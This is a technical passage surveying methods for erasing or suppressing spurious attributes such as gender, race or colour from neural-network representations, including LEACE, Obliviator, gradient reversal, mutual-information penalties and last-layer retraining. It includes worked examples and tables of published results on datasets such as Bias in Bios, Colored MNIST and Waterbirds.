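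Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that the answers of a two-class linear classifier cannot reveal a binary attribute if the layer meets a stricter condition, which is that it is guarded against linear probes with only two levels of confidence. The loss of such a probe depends only on how many of its answers are right, so the condition in effect requires that no linear rule predict the attribute more accurately than a constant guess. LEACE does not guarantee this, as the 90% accurate colour rule for the two-number layer showed.

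With more classes, a classifier's predictions can reveal the attribute completely. Suppose red images lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and green ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), but a linear classifier with four classes can assign each corner its own class, which reveals the colour. This is possible because the four scores are linear in h, but picking the highest is not. This is a worst case, but *Bias in Bios* has 28 classes and a language model has thousands of possible output words, so there are many ways for such leaks to occur.

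### Comparing whole distributions

An early response was to apply linear erasure to transformed activations. A kernel, k(u, v), measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product of their transformed versions. With a quadratic kernel, the transformed version of h includes h², so a linear method can detect colour in the one-number layer. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the RLACE game in this way. The method stopped probes with the same kernel, but probes with other kernels could still recover gender. Deleting a direction from the transformed activations protects only against linear probes of those activations.

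Three more recent methods use kernels to compare whole distributions. All three work on frozen activations, unlike adversarial training, which changes the network itself. One measure of the difference between the red and green distributions is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (mean k over red pairs) + (mean k over green pairs) − 2 × (mean k over red–green pairs)

If k(u, v) is the ordinary dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the group means, which is zero in the one-number layer. With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), MMD² is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. For σ = 1, MMD² in the one-number layer is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355.

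Density matching minimises MMD². The other two methods minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums squared covariances between functions of h' and functions of a. For a binary attribute, HSIC is a multiple of MMD², just as Cov(h', a) is a multiple of the difference between the group means. The three methods therefore have nearly the same objective, but they differ in how they may change h and how they preserve everything else.

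### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, also called LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions. It writes the projection as UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and minimises

MMD²(red h', green h') + γ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term keeps UUᵀ close to a true projection, and a final step replaces UUᵀ with the nearest true projection. Training needs the attribute but not the task label. The version that worked best starts by removing the difference between the group means with an orthogonal form of LEACE. With 150 dimensions left, a probe predicted gender from the biographies with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 82.1% without this first step.

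| Dimensions kept (BERT, *Bias in Bios*) | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no removal) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The method has no guarantee against nonlinear probes, because training may not bring MMD² to zero. Using a projection can also force it to remove useful information. Suppose a hidden value h is −1 or +1 for red images and −2 or +2 for green ones, and its sign shows the digit's shape. The only projection that hides the colour deletes h, which also removes the shape. On the tweets, race accuracy fell to 57.2% only when the method kept just 15 of 300 dimensions, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods did better there, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

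The probes were standard one-hidden-layer networks trained for at most 20 passes through the data, and the figures are averages over five runs. A determined adversary would use stronger probes and keep the best result.

### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each round has two steps:

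1. Train an encoder that makes HSIC(h', a) small while keeping h' dependent on the original activations, on the encoder's own input and, if available, on the task label. The loss is HSIC(h', a) minus a weighted sum of the HSIC values to be preserved.
2. Find nonlinear functions of h' that have no covariance with a but covary strongly with the things to be preserved. Their values become the next encoder's input.

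The rounds continue until probes for the attribute do little better than a constant guess. With a single encoder, even one with four hidden layers, the gender probe's accuracy fell at first but levelled off before full erasure.

With a suitable kernel, an HSIC of exactly zero means that h' and a are independent, so no probe could recover a from h'. But the training problem has no closed-form solution, and nothing guarantees that the rounds bring the HSIC to zero. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. They tested each result with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, classifiers that can draw intricate boundaries, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten.

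### Encoding and decoding

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a different way to preserve information. An encoder e turns h into h', and a decoder d has to reconstruct h from h' and the true value of the attribute. The loss is

mean of ‖h − d(h', a)‖² + λ · HSIC(h', a)

Since the decoder receives the colour separately, h' does not need to contain it. In the layer with red images at ±1 and green ones at ±2, the encoder can output just the sign of h, which preserves the shape and removes the colour. The decoder then recovers h by multiplying the sign by 1 for red or 2 for green.

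The paper proves that this is the best possible outcome under ideal conditions. Assume that a and some other information u, independent of a, together determine h, and that both can be recovered from it. If h' is independent of a, then

I(h; h') = H(h | a) − H(h | h', a)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so h' keeps as much information about h as any encoding independent of a can. The theorem does not show that training reaches these conditions. Its new content is mainly about preservation, since independence from the attribute is one of its premises.

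The encoded vector has 512 numbers and needs a newly trained classifier, but the decoder can return activations in the original format with the attribute switched, which a frozen classifier can use. When gender was switched from female to male on the BERT biographies, a frozen gender probe predicted "male" 99.9% of the time, and a frozen occupation classifier was still 78.2% accurate.

### Results on the same biographies

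All three methods were tested on erasing gender from BERT's activations on *Bias in Bios*. The approximate figures below come from Simai and colleagues, who ran Obliviator with and without occupation labels. Density matching has its own published figures.

| Method | Uses occupation labels | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy | Probe for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | no | 55.9% | 65.5% | one hidden layer, average of five |
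| Obliviator | no | about 56% | about 56% | five hidden layers, best of three |
| Obliviator | yes | about 56% | about 61% | five hidden layers, best of three |
| Encoder–decoder | no | about 56% | about 74% | five hidden layers, best of three |

The encoder–decoder method loses about 6 points of occupation accuracy, far less than the others. Density matching's apparent advantage over Obliviator is unreliable because density matching was tested with a weaker probe. When Simai and colleagues tested all the methods the same way, density matching fell below the encoder–decoder curve.

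The advantage also held for three other language models. When a gender probe's accuracy on DeepSeek's activations was about 57%, the encoder–decoder method kept occupation accuracy at 76.3%, compared with roughly 50% to 70% for Obliviator. On the tweets, it matched the labelled version of Obliviator at predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and beat it at predicting sentiment once little information about race remained. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

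### The cost of a correlated attribute

All three methods aim to make h' independent of the attribute overall, rather than within each class. Because a spurious attribute is correlated with the label, this limits how well h' can predict the label, however good the encoder is.

In the running example, independence means that any classifier on h' predicts +1 for the same share q of red images as of green images. Since 90% of red images belong to class +1, the error on red images is at least |0.9 − q|. Only 10% of green images belong to that class, so the error on green images is at least |q − 0.1|. These errors add up to at least 0.8, so the average error is at least 40%, and no classifier on h' can exceed 60% accuracy on images with the training correlation, whatever the erasure method.

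The result is even worse for the two-number layer h = (y, a). An encoder can make h' independent of colour only by giving every image the same output or by recording just whether colour and class match, and neither output reveals the class. After LEACE, a classifier could still identify the class every time, because h' was not fully independent of colour.

Akbari and colleagues measured how the damage from erasure grows as dialect and sentiment become more correlated. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the proportions reversed for sad tweets, and ran Obliviator without sentiment labels.

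| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Hiding race led to a loss of less than one point with balanced data, but almost 15 with the strongest skew. Akbari and colleagues say the loss grew because the skewed sample gives a biased estimate of HSIC. That is reasonable if the attribute and label are unrelated in the wider population. If the population itself is skewed, though, even a perfect estimate would not remove the conflict between hiding the attribute and predicting the label. Fitting the method to balanced data would avoid this conflict, as with linear erasure.

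The theorem behind the encoder–decoder method has the same limitation, because it assumes that the information to be kept is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues tested violations of this assumption in a simulation, gradually increasing the attribute's dependence on one of three hidden numbers. The erasure still reduced probes to chance. The two unrelated numbers remained almost intact, but the third became steadily harder to recover as the dependence grew.

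### Why failed probes do not prove removal

A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the information is hard to learn. For example, an encoder could output values with three decimal places, where the last digit is even for red images and odd for green ones. Most probes would do no better than chance, although the last digit gives the colour exactly.

When Akbari and colleagues erased gender using a single encoder with four hidden layers, their neural probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. They then reduced the number of dimensions of h' with the second step of their method and retrained the neural probes, which did about as well as the support vector machine. Reducing the dimensions cannot add information about gender, so the first neural probes had missed information that was already in h'.

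Results for the encoder–decoder method also varied with the kind of probe. On the task of predicting mentions, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. A constant guess is right 50.1% of the time.

A statistical test can detect dependence without training a probe. Simai and colleagues calculated HSIC between h' and race on held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large HSIC becomes by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples with a 5% threshold, so about one would fail even if the two were independent.

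| Tweets per sample | Dependence detected, mention task | Dependence detected, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erasure had reduced HSIC at least 84-fold on the mention task and 67-fold on the sentiment task. Some dependence remained, but it was too weak to detect in samples of 1,000 tweets.

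## Retraining the network so that the layer drops the attribute

The erasure methods described so far edit the activations of a trained network. Researchers can instead train the feature extractor, or encoder, to put less of the attribute into h. Because the encoder receives the whole input, it may extract useful information that a frozen layer has already lost.

### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced gradient reversal for networks that learn from labelled images of one kind, such as computer graphics, and then have to classify images of another kind, such as photographs. The attribute to be hidden was the kind of image, but the method works the same way for colour. The network gets an extra part, the attribute head, which is a small classifier that predicts a from h. Each training step then goes as follows:

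1. The encoder turns a batch of images into activations h.
2. The classifier predicts y from h, with loss L_y, and the attribute head predicts a from h, with loss L_a.
3. The classifier's weights change so as to reduce L_y, and the head's weights change so as to reduce L_a.
4. The encoder's weights change so as to reduce L_y and increase L_a.

The encoder and the classifier therefore minimise the combined loss

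L_y − λL_a

while the head, their adversary, minimises L_a. The factor λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and μ for the learning rate, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_a/∂θ)

In practice, this takes one extra layer between h and the head. The layer passes h on unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the head by −λ. The rest of the training needs only ordinary software. Brown and colleagues used the same kind of layer to test for shortcuts, with both positive and negative factors.

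A small calculation shows what the reversed gradient does in the running example. Suppose the encoder outputs one number, h = s·y + k·a, with both weights equal to 1, and that the classifier and the head both use h itself as their score. With logistic loss, the average pushes on the two weights are:

| Encoder weight | Push from the label loss | Push from the reversed attribute loss | Total for λ = 1 |
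|---|---|---|---|
| s (shape) | +0.157 | −0.057 | +0.100 |
| k (colour) | +0.057 | −0.157 | −0.100 |

The encoder relies more on shape and less on colour, as intended. But the reversed gradient also pushes down the weight on shape, because the head can use shape to predict colour in the 90% of images where the two match. If λ is above about 2.7, the weight on shape falls too.

### A fresh probe recovers the attribute

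During training, the head's accuracy usually drops to chance, which suggests that the layer no longer encodes the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, with a head that predicted the author's race, gender or age. Labels and attributes were balanced, so chance was 50% for both. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the head, on the same tweets.

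| Task | Attribute | New probe, ordinary training | New probe, gradient reversal | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The head's own accuracy was within four points of 50% in every case. Gradient reversal had removed some of the information, but very little about gender or age. On 166,000 tweets outside the sentiment encoder's training data, a probe for race had an even higher accuracy of 59.7%.

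Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by using up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and up to ten heads at once. The best settings lowered the probes' accuracy to 54.8% for race on the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age, but no setting was best for all three. With λ = 5, accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at chance, and with ten heads the encoder could not learn its main task. When they skewed the data so that race and sentiment were correlated, larger heads made the leak worse, raising the new probe's accuracy from 60.6% with the standard head to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

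Probes could also recover the attributes from the tweets used to train the encoder, so overfitting does not explain the leak. Rare words may partly explain it. Tweets for which the probes consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, and the adversary has few chances to correct the encoding of a rare word.

### Why fooling the adversary is not removal

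An adversary is a single probe trained while the encoder keeps changing. Suppose the encoder represents colour in one coordinate, and the adversary learns to predict red when that coordinate is positive. The encoder can make those predictions wrong by reversing the sign, and can reverse it again once the adversary has adjusted. The adversary then performs near chance on average, while a new probe trained on the frozen encoder predicts colour perfectly.

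Training the head to its optimum before every encoder update would prevent this. Ganin and Lempitsky's justification assumes an optimal head, whose loss measures how different the two groups' activations are. But Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, point out that the gradient from an optimal head is close to zero, so the encoder would learn almost nothing from it.

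A correlation between attribute and label causes a further problem, which Kumar and colleagues proved for linear encoders on top of a frozen layer. Under conditions similar to those of their lemma on probes, there is always an encoder that uses the attribute, leaves the adversary exactly as accurate as a clean encoder would, and gives the main classifier a larger margin. An example needs only a shape coordinate and a colour coordinate, which the encoder combines into one number:

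| Image | Share of training images | (shape, colour) | Clean encoder, shape only | Tilted encoder, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class +1, red (matching) | 45% | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Class −1, green (matching) | 45% | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| Class +1, green (conflicting) | 5% | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Class −1, red (conflicting) | 5% | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |

With either encoder, the classifier is always right and the best linear adversary is right about colour 90% of the time. The tilted encoder has the larger margin, so training favours it. But it misclassifies a strongly green digit of class +1 at (1, −1.5), which the clean encoder classifies correctly. A nonlinear adversary would penalise the clean encoder more than the tilted one, because each of the clean encoder's four outputs identifies the colour. With some further assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that the tilted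 encoder can also have the lower combined loss.

Their experiments with a fine-tuned language model did not rely on these assumptions. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic sentences, ordinary training gave a score of zero, and adversarial training gave a higher score. When they started from a classifier that ignored the attribute, a few rounds of adversarial updates made it use the attribute.

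Kumar and colleagues also point out that the leak Elazar and Goldberg found does not prove that the sentiment classifier uses race.

### Penalising mutual information

The mutual information I(h; a) is the number of bits that h reveals about a, by any route, linear or nonlinear. Several methods therefore minimise

L_y + λI(h; a)

The difficulty is that nobody can calculate I(h; a) exactly for a real layer. *Learning Not to Learn*, which Kim and colleagues published in 2019, starts from this loss, but Ragonesi and colleagues note that its implementation relies on an adversary and gradient reversal. They replaced the adversary with a neural network T that estimates the mutual information from a lower bound:

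I(h; a) ≥ mean of T(h, a) over real pairs − log(mean of exp T(h, a) over shuffled pairs)

A real pair combines an image's activations with that image's colour, and a shuffled pair combines them with the colour of a random image. If h contains no information about colour, T can't distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and the right-hand side is at most zero. In the digit experiments, T takes 80 steps to raise the estimate before each encoder step to lower it. T can train to convergence each time because its gradients do not vanish, unlike an adversary's.

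The procedure still has a maximisation inside a minimisation, and it shares a weakness with gradient reversal. It minimises a lower bound, so the loss does not penalise the encoder for information that T fails to detect.

*Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces cross-sample adversarial debiasing (CSAD). CSAD splits h into features for the label and features for the attribute, and penalises the mutual information between them. An ordinary estimator of mutual information treats two sets of features as a real pair only if they come from the same image. When the label is shape and the attribute is colour, CSAD also pairs the shape features of one image with the colour features of other images of nearly the same colour. This prevents the encoder from removing information about one shade of red from the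 shape features while keeping information about another.

Researchers tested all three methods on the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, where less colour variation means a stronger correlation between colour and digit. The colour variation in training was between 0.02 and 0.05. Some of the papers call this quantity a variance and others a standard deviation.

| Method | Variation 0.020 | Variation 0.030 | Variation 0.050 |
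|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6% | 66.4% | 87.0% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| Mutual information backpropagation | 86.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| CSAD | 94.3% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

Pairing across images explains only part of CSAD's advantage. At a variation of 0.020, CSAD reached 89.6% by splitting features into two sets and using an ordinary estimator. Pairing across images raised that to 93.3%, and comparing the neighbourhoods of images added a final percentage point.

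λ is hard to choose because a validation set drawn from the same source has the same skew as the training data. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest using the largest λ at which the network still fits its training labels and the estimated information still falls. This choice also gave better accuracy on randomly coloured images of digits.

The gains were smaller on photographs of faces. Networks learned to recognise a person's sex from images of young women and older men, and were then tested on older women and young men. Accuracy rose from 59.9% with ordinary training to 68.4% with mutual information backpropagation and 70.4% with CSAD. Ragonesi and colleagues trained on only 2,000 of the images, because with the full set their ordinary network did much better than the published baseline. Some of the reported benefit on this dataset may therefore depend on a weak baseline.

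### A limit on hiding a correlated attribute

Li and colleagues proved a bound that applies to every one of these methods, and to erasure as well:

I(h; y) ≤ I(h; a) + H(y | a)

H(y | a) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known, so it is small when the correlation is strong. A short proof takes three steps:

I(h; y) ≤ I(h; y, a)

I(h; y, a) = I(h; a) + I(h; y | a)

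I(h; y | a) ≤ H(y | a)

The first line holds because h reveals at least as much about the label and attribute together as about the label alone. The second is the chain rule, which splits this information into what h reveals about the attribute and what it adds about the label once the attribute is known. The third holds because h cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there is.

In the running example, the label carries 1 bit, and

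H(y | a) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

A layer that is independent of colour can therefore keep at most 0.469 bits about the digit's class. The true limit is lower, at 0.2 bits. The best such layer reveals the class of every conflicting image and of one matching image in nine, and nothing about the rest. Among both red and green images, it reveals class +1 for 10% and class −1 for another 10%, so its output is independent of colour. A classifier gets the revealed 20% right and, by guessing, half of the remaining 80%, which gives the 60% ceiling derived in the previous section.

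If colour completely determines the class, H(y | a) is zero and the bound becomes I(h; y) ≤ I(h; a). Removing all information about colour from the layer then also removes all information about the class.

Li and colleagues tested existing methods near this extreme. On Colored MNIST, they reduced the colour variation below the usual range, trained each network 15 times, and looked for the largest variation at which a method no longer beat ordinary training. This breaking point was 0.012 for EnD (a method that pushes apart the activations of images with the same colour), 0.009 for Learning Not to Learn, 0.007 for mutual information backpropagation and 0.002 for CSAD. With no variation, every method performed close to chance. Learning Not to Learn and EnD perform similarly in the usual range but have different breaking points, so results in that range do not predict how well a method works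 when the correlation is stronger.

For CelebA, researchers removed all images of blond men and non-blond women from the training set, which left 89,754 images in which sex determined hair colour. They then trained networks with six methods, including Learning Not to Learn, EnD and CSAD.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Range for the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four groups of equal size | 66.1% | 63.2–66.8% |
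| Accuracy, bias-conflicting images only | 33.9% | 29.1–33.9% |
| Estimated I(h; a) | 0.57 | 0.55–0.57 |

The 0.57 is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and equals the total uncertainty about sex in this training set, so the layers still contained nearly all the information about sex. CSAD had the lowest accuracy on conflicting images, 29.1%. Zhu and colleagues had reported that, with the original training set, CSAD was 87.5% accurate on conflicting images, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. The same six methods also failed on census records in which sex determined income. Their accuracy on conflicting records was at most 1.4%, about the same as with ordinary training.

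When Li and colleagues put conflicting photographs back in stages, accuracy improved first, while I(h; a) stayed high. The methods began to reduce I(h; a) only beyond the breaking point. The researchers attribute this to the losses giving more weight to accuracy.

### Why full independence asks too much

The bound is sometimes a reason to change the goal from reducing I(h; a) to reducing the conditional leakage I(h; a | y). In the running example, a user would want a layer that holds only the digit's shape. But shape predicts colour in the training data, so I(h; a) for this layer is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and a penalty on I(h; a) would push the network away from this ideal because of a correlation in the data. I(h; a | y) is zero for this layer, because shape does not predict colour among images of one class.

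Moderate penalties can still help. The class alone predicts colour to some extent, and an encoder can discard any further information about colour in h without losing information about the class. Discarding this further information therefore harms classification least. Only a strong penalty forces the encoder to discard shape as well.

The bound also does not prove that a network trained on perfectly correlated data must fail on recoloured digits, since a layer that encodes only shape satisfies the bound. The failures occur because colour and shape agree in every training image, so both fit the labels equally well and nothing in the data favours shape. Something other than the training data must favour it, and Li and colleagues suggest additional unlabelled data as one possibility.

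### Guidance from a specialist teacher

Boland and colleagues supply that outside information through a second network, the teacher, which learns from a small set of clean images. A student network then learns from the large, skewed dataset while imitating the teacher, a procedure called distillation. Ordinary distillation compares only the two networks' final answers. Here, both networks have the layer-by-layer disease probes described earlier, and the student's loss is

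L_y + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the predictions of the student's and the teacher's probes at layer i, and KL measures the difference between them. The sum also includes the final answers. After each epoch, the student's own layers stay frozen while its probes train again, so that they keep up with its changing activations.

The loss trains each layer of the student to predict the diagnosis with about the same confidence as the same layer in a network trained on data without the mark. It does not directly penalize the student for encoding the mark. This approach follows from the measurements described earlier, in which shortcuts made intermediate layers overconfident.

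The main test used the chest X-rays in which every collapsed lung came with an artificial mark, and a teacher trained on a clean 20% of the images. The table shows the difference between the share of collapsed lungs the network detected with the mark and the share it detected without it. A difference of 0 is ideal, and 1 means the network relied entirely on the mark.

| Training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
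|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Marked images, no teacher | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Teacher guides the final answer only | 0.831 | 0.662 | 0.424 |
| Teacher also guides 5 intermediate layers | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Teacher also guides all 17 intermediate layers | 0.272 | 0.083 | 0.028 |

The correlation was perfect, as in the CelebA test where the six methods failed, but the teacher could recognize the disease without the mark. Guidance inside the network made a large difference, and guiding five layers chosen at random in each epoch worked about as well as guiding all 17. On X-rays from another hospital, the students' AUROC was between 0.733 and 0.763, compared with 0.737 for a network trained on clean images.

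The teacher's training on the task also mattered. A teacher trained only on everyday photographs gave lower AUROC than the specialist teacher with every mark. So did a version with no teacher, which pushed the intermediate probes towards uncertainty. For noise, however, both alternatives left a slightly smaller gap than the specialist did.

The method depends on finding clean images. When 5% of the diseased lungs in the teacher's data carried the noise or the fixed square, the student was noticeably worse. With the randomly placed square, its performance held up at 15%. Teachers trained at a different hospital also worked, but needed more images. On simulated brain scans with a subtler and weaker distortion, distillation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

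Boland and colleagues compared their students with data augmentation and with two methods that give more weight to difficult groups, but not with the teacher alone. The other methods had no separate set of clean images, so part of the students' advantage may come from the clean data rather than from distillation.

### Debiasify: a network as its own teacher

Debiasify, the method by Bayasi and colleagues, needs neither clean images nor attribute labels. It uses a deep layer of the network to guide a shallow one:

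1. Train the network briefly, with one classifier on the deep layer and an additional one on the shallow layer.
2. Within each class, group the images into clusters by their shallow activations. The hope is that images in a cluster share an attribute, such as the background.
3. Continue training with a penalty on the difference between each cluster's shallow activations and the deep activations of the whole class, measured by the squared maximum mean discrepancy.
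4. At the same time, penalise differences between the two classifiers' answers.

The third step compares distributions within a class, so it targets conditional leakage and avoids the conflict with the label. If the clusters match the backgrounds, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water should end up with similar shallow activations. After this training, linear probes for sex in CelebA were less accurate at every depth.

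| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Skin lesions (Fitzpatrick) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.3% | 36.7% |
| Group DRO, which uses attribute labels | 85.3% | 56.1% |
| Debiasify without the cluster penalty | 83.3% | 46.5% |
| Debiasify | 87.8% | 59.2% |

The skin-lesion task has three diagnoses, with skin tone as the attribute. Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, trains directly for the worst group. On Waterbirds, about 10 of the 14 points gained remain without the cluster penalty, so most of the improvement seems to come from the second classifier and its agreement with the first, rather than from making the clusters alike.

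For brown hair in CelebA, Bayasi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% and an average over the groups of 86.2%. The worst group cannot be more accurate than the average, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The brown hair result was also one of the largest improvements they reported.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the aim is accurate answers, the layer may not need to drop the attribute. Last-layer retraining freezes the encoder and replaces the final linear layer with one trained on data in which the attribute and label are unrelated. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued for this method in their 2022 paper "Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations".

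Suppose the last hidden layer in the running example outputs a clear colour coordinate, a, and a noisy shape coordinate, y plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. A linear classifier fitted by least squares gives these results:

| Data for the last layer | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Accuracy, matching images | Accuracy, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% matching | 0.26 | 0.59 | 99.9% | 11% |
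| Balanced | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The layer is the same in both rows, and a probe could recover colour from it perfectly, so only the classifier's use of colour has changed. The new classifier is less accurate on matching images because it has lost a helpful cue. Noise in the shape coordinate also limits accuracy, and no choice of last layer can remove that limit.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on real networks, a last layer trained on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the additional error. But they trained these layers alongside the encoder, on as many clean images as the skewed training set contained. Someone who retrains the last layer afterwards usually has far fewer clean images. With the 224 images of a balanced Waterbirds subset, the new classifier can overfit as easily as a probe.

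The X-ray experiments, in which guiding only the final answer left most of the gap, are not directly comparable with this result. The student's last layer was still learning from marked images, and the mark predicted the label perfectly. A fairer comparison would freeze the network trained on marked X-rays and refit its last layer on the teacher's clean images. If that closed most of the gap, the teacher would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the encoder had probably failed to learn the features of the disease, and the earlier layers would need retraining too.

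Last-layer retraining does not help when the attribute must stay secret, as with the hospital that shares activations but not its patients' treatment history, because anyone who receives h can still train a probe to predict the attribute from it.

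## Finding and suppressing attributes that nobody has labelled

To train a probe for colour, a researcher needs to know the colour of every image, and must first suspect that colour matters. An audit of chest X-rays for age, sex and race will not find a metal token in the corner of the picture. Methods that look for unsuspected attributes start from the layer itself, and most of them follow the same four steps:

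1. Split the activations into features, each with its own direction in activation space.
2. Rank the features by some sign that the network relies on them wrongly.
3. Look at the inputs that activate the top features most strongly.
4. Switch off the features that seem spurious.

The split usually has the form

h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

where dₖ is the direction of feature k, cₖ is its strength in this input (never negative), and b is a constant vector. Switching off a set of features B gives

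h' = h − (sum of cₖdₖ over the features in B)

Projecting out a known direction removes everything along it, whereas switching off a feature subtracts only the part that the split assigns to that feature. The result of switching off a feature therefore depends on how good the split is.

### Splitting a layer into parts

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start with a finished image classifier and a held-out set of images with class labels but no attribute labels. For each class, they take the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches, and record the patches' activations just before the classifier. The layer they use outputs no negative numbers. They stack the activations into a matrix A, with one row per patch, and apply non-negative matrix factorisation:

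minimise ½‖A − CDᵀ‖², with no negative entries in C or D

The columns of D are the directions dₖ, and each row of C holds the strengths for one patch. Nothing in the sum can cancel out, so the method has to build each patch from parts, such as some foliage and some feathers. For a new image, D stays fixed and a least-squares fit finds the non-negative strengths.

The ranking relies on the network's mistakes. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the network calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. A missed waterbird still has a waterbird's bill and feet, so what it lacks is probably a watery background. A landbird that passes for a waterbird has no such bill or feet, so the background probably misled the network. To find out which features would correct the mistake, Vitry and colleagues take one gradient step on the activations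 and leave the weights alone:

h* = h − s · ∂L/∂h

Here L is the loss for the correct label and s is the step size. They set any negative entries of h* to zero, split h and h* into features, and count a feature as active if its strength is above zero. For each feature and class,

E₁ = (share of false negatives in which the step switches the feature on) − (share in which it switches it off)

E₂ = (share of false positives in which the step switches the feature off) − (share in which it switches it on)

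score = (E₁ + E₂)/2

In the running example, suppose the network misses 10 green digits of class +1, and the step switches the "red" feature on in 8 of them. Suppose the network also wrongly assigns 20 red digits to class +1, and the step switches "red" off in 14 of them. If the step never switches "red" off in the first group or on in the second, the score is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. The feature for the shape of class +1 is already active in the missed digits and absent from the wrongly accepted ones, so it scores close to zero.

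With two classes and a linear last layer, the gradient step for every false negative of a class points in the same direction, towards the weights of the correct class, and varies only in length. Vitry and colleagues set s to 20,000 because the score became more reliable as the step grew, and a step that long probably outweighs the original activations. The score therefore mostly finds features that favour a class, are missing from its false negatives and are present in its false positives. A core feature can also fit this description, for example if the network misclassifies waterbirds whose bills are hidden.

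### What happened when the features were switched off

Vitry and colleagues switched off every feature with a score above 0.55 and rescaled h' to the length of h. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen features. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs. For Colored MNIST, they also varied the colours in the held-out set used to find the features.

| Dataset | Colours in the held-out set | Before | Flagged features off | Random features off |
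|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | – | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | – | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | paired with digits as in training | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST | unrelated to digits | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Colored MNIST | paired with different digits | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

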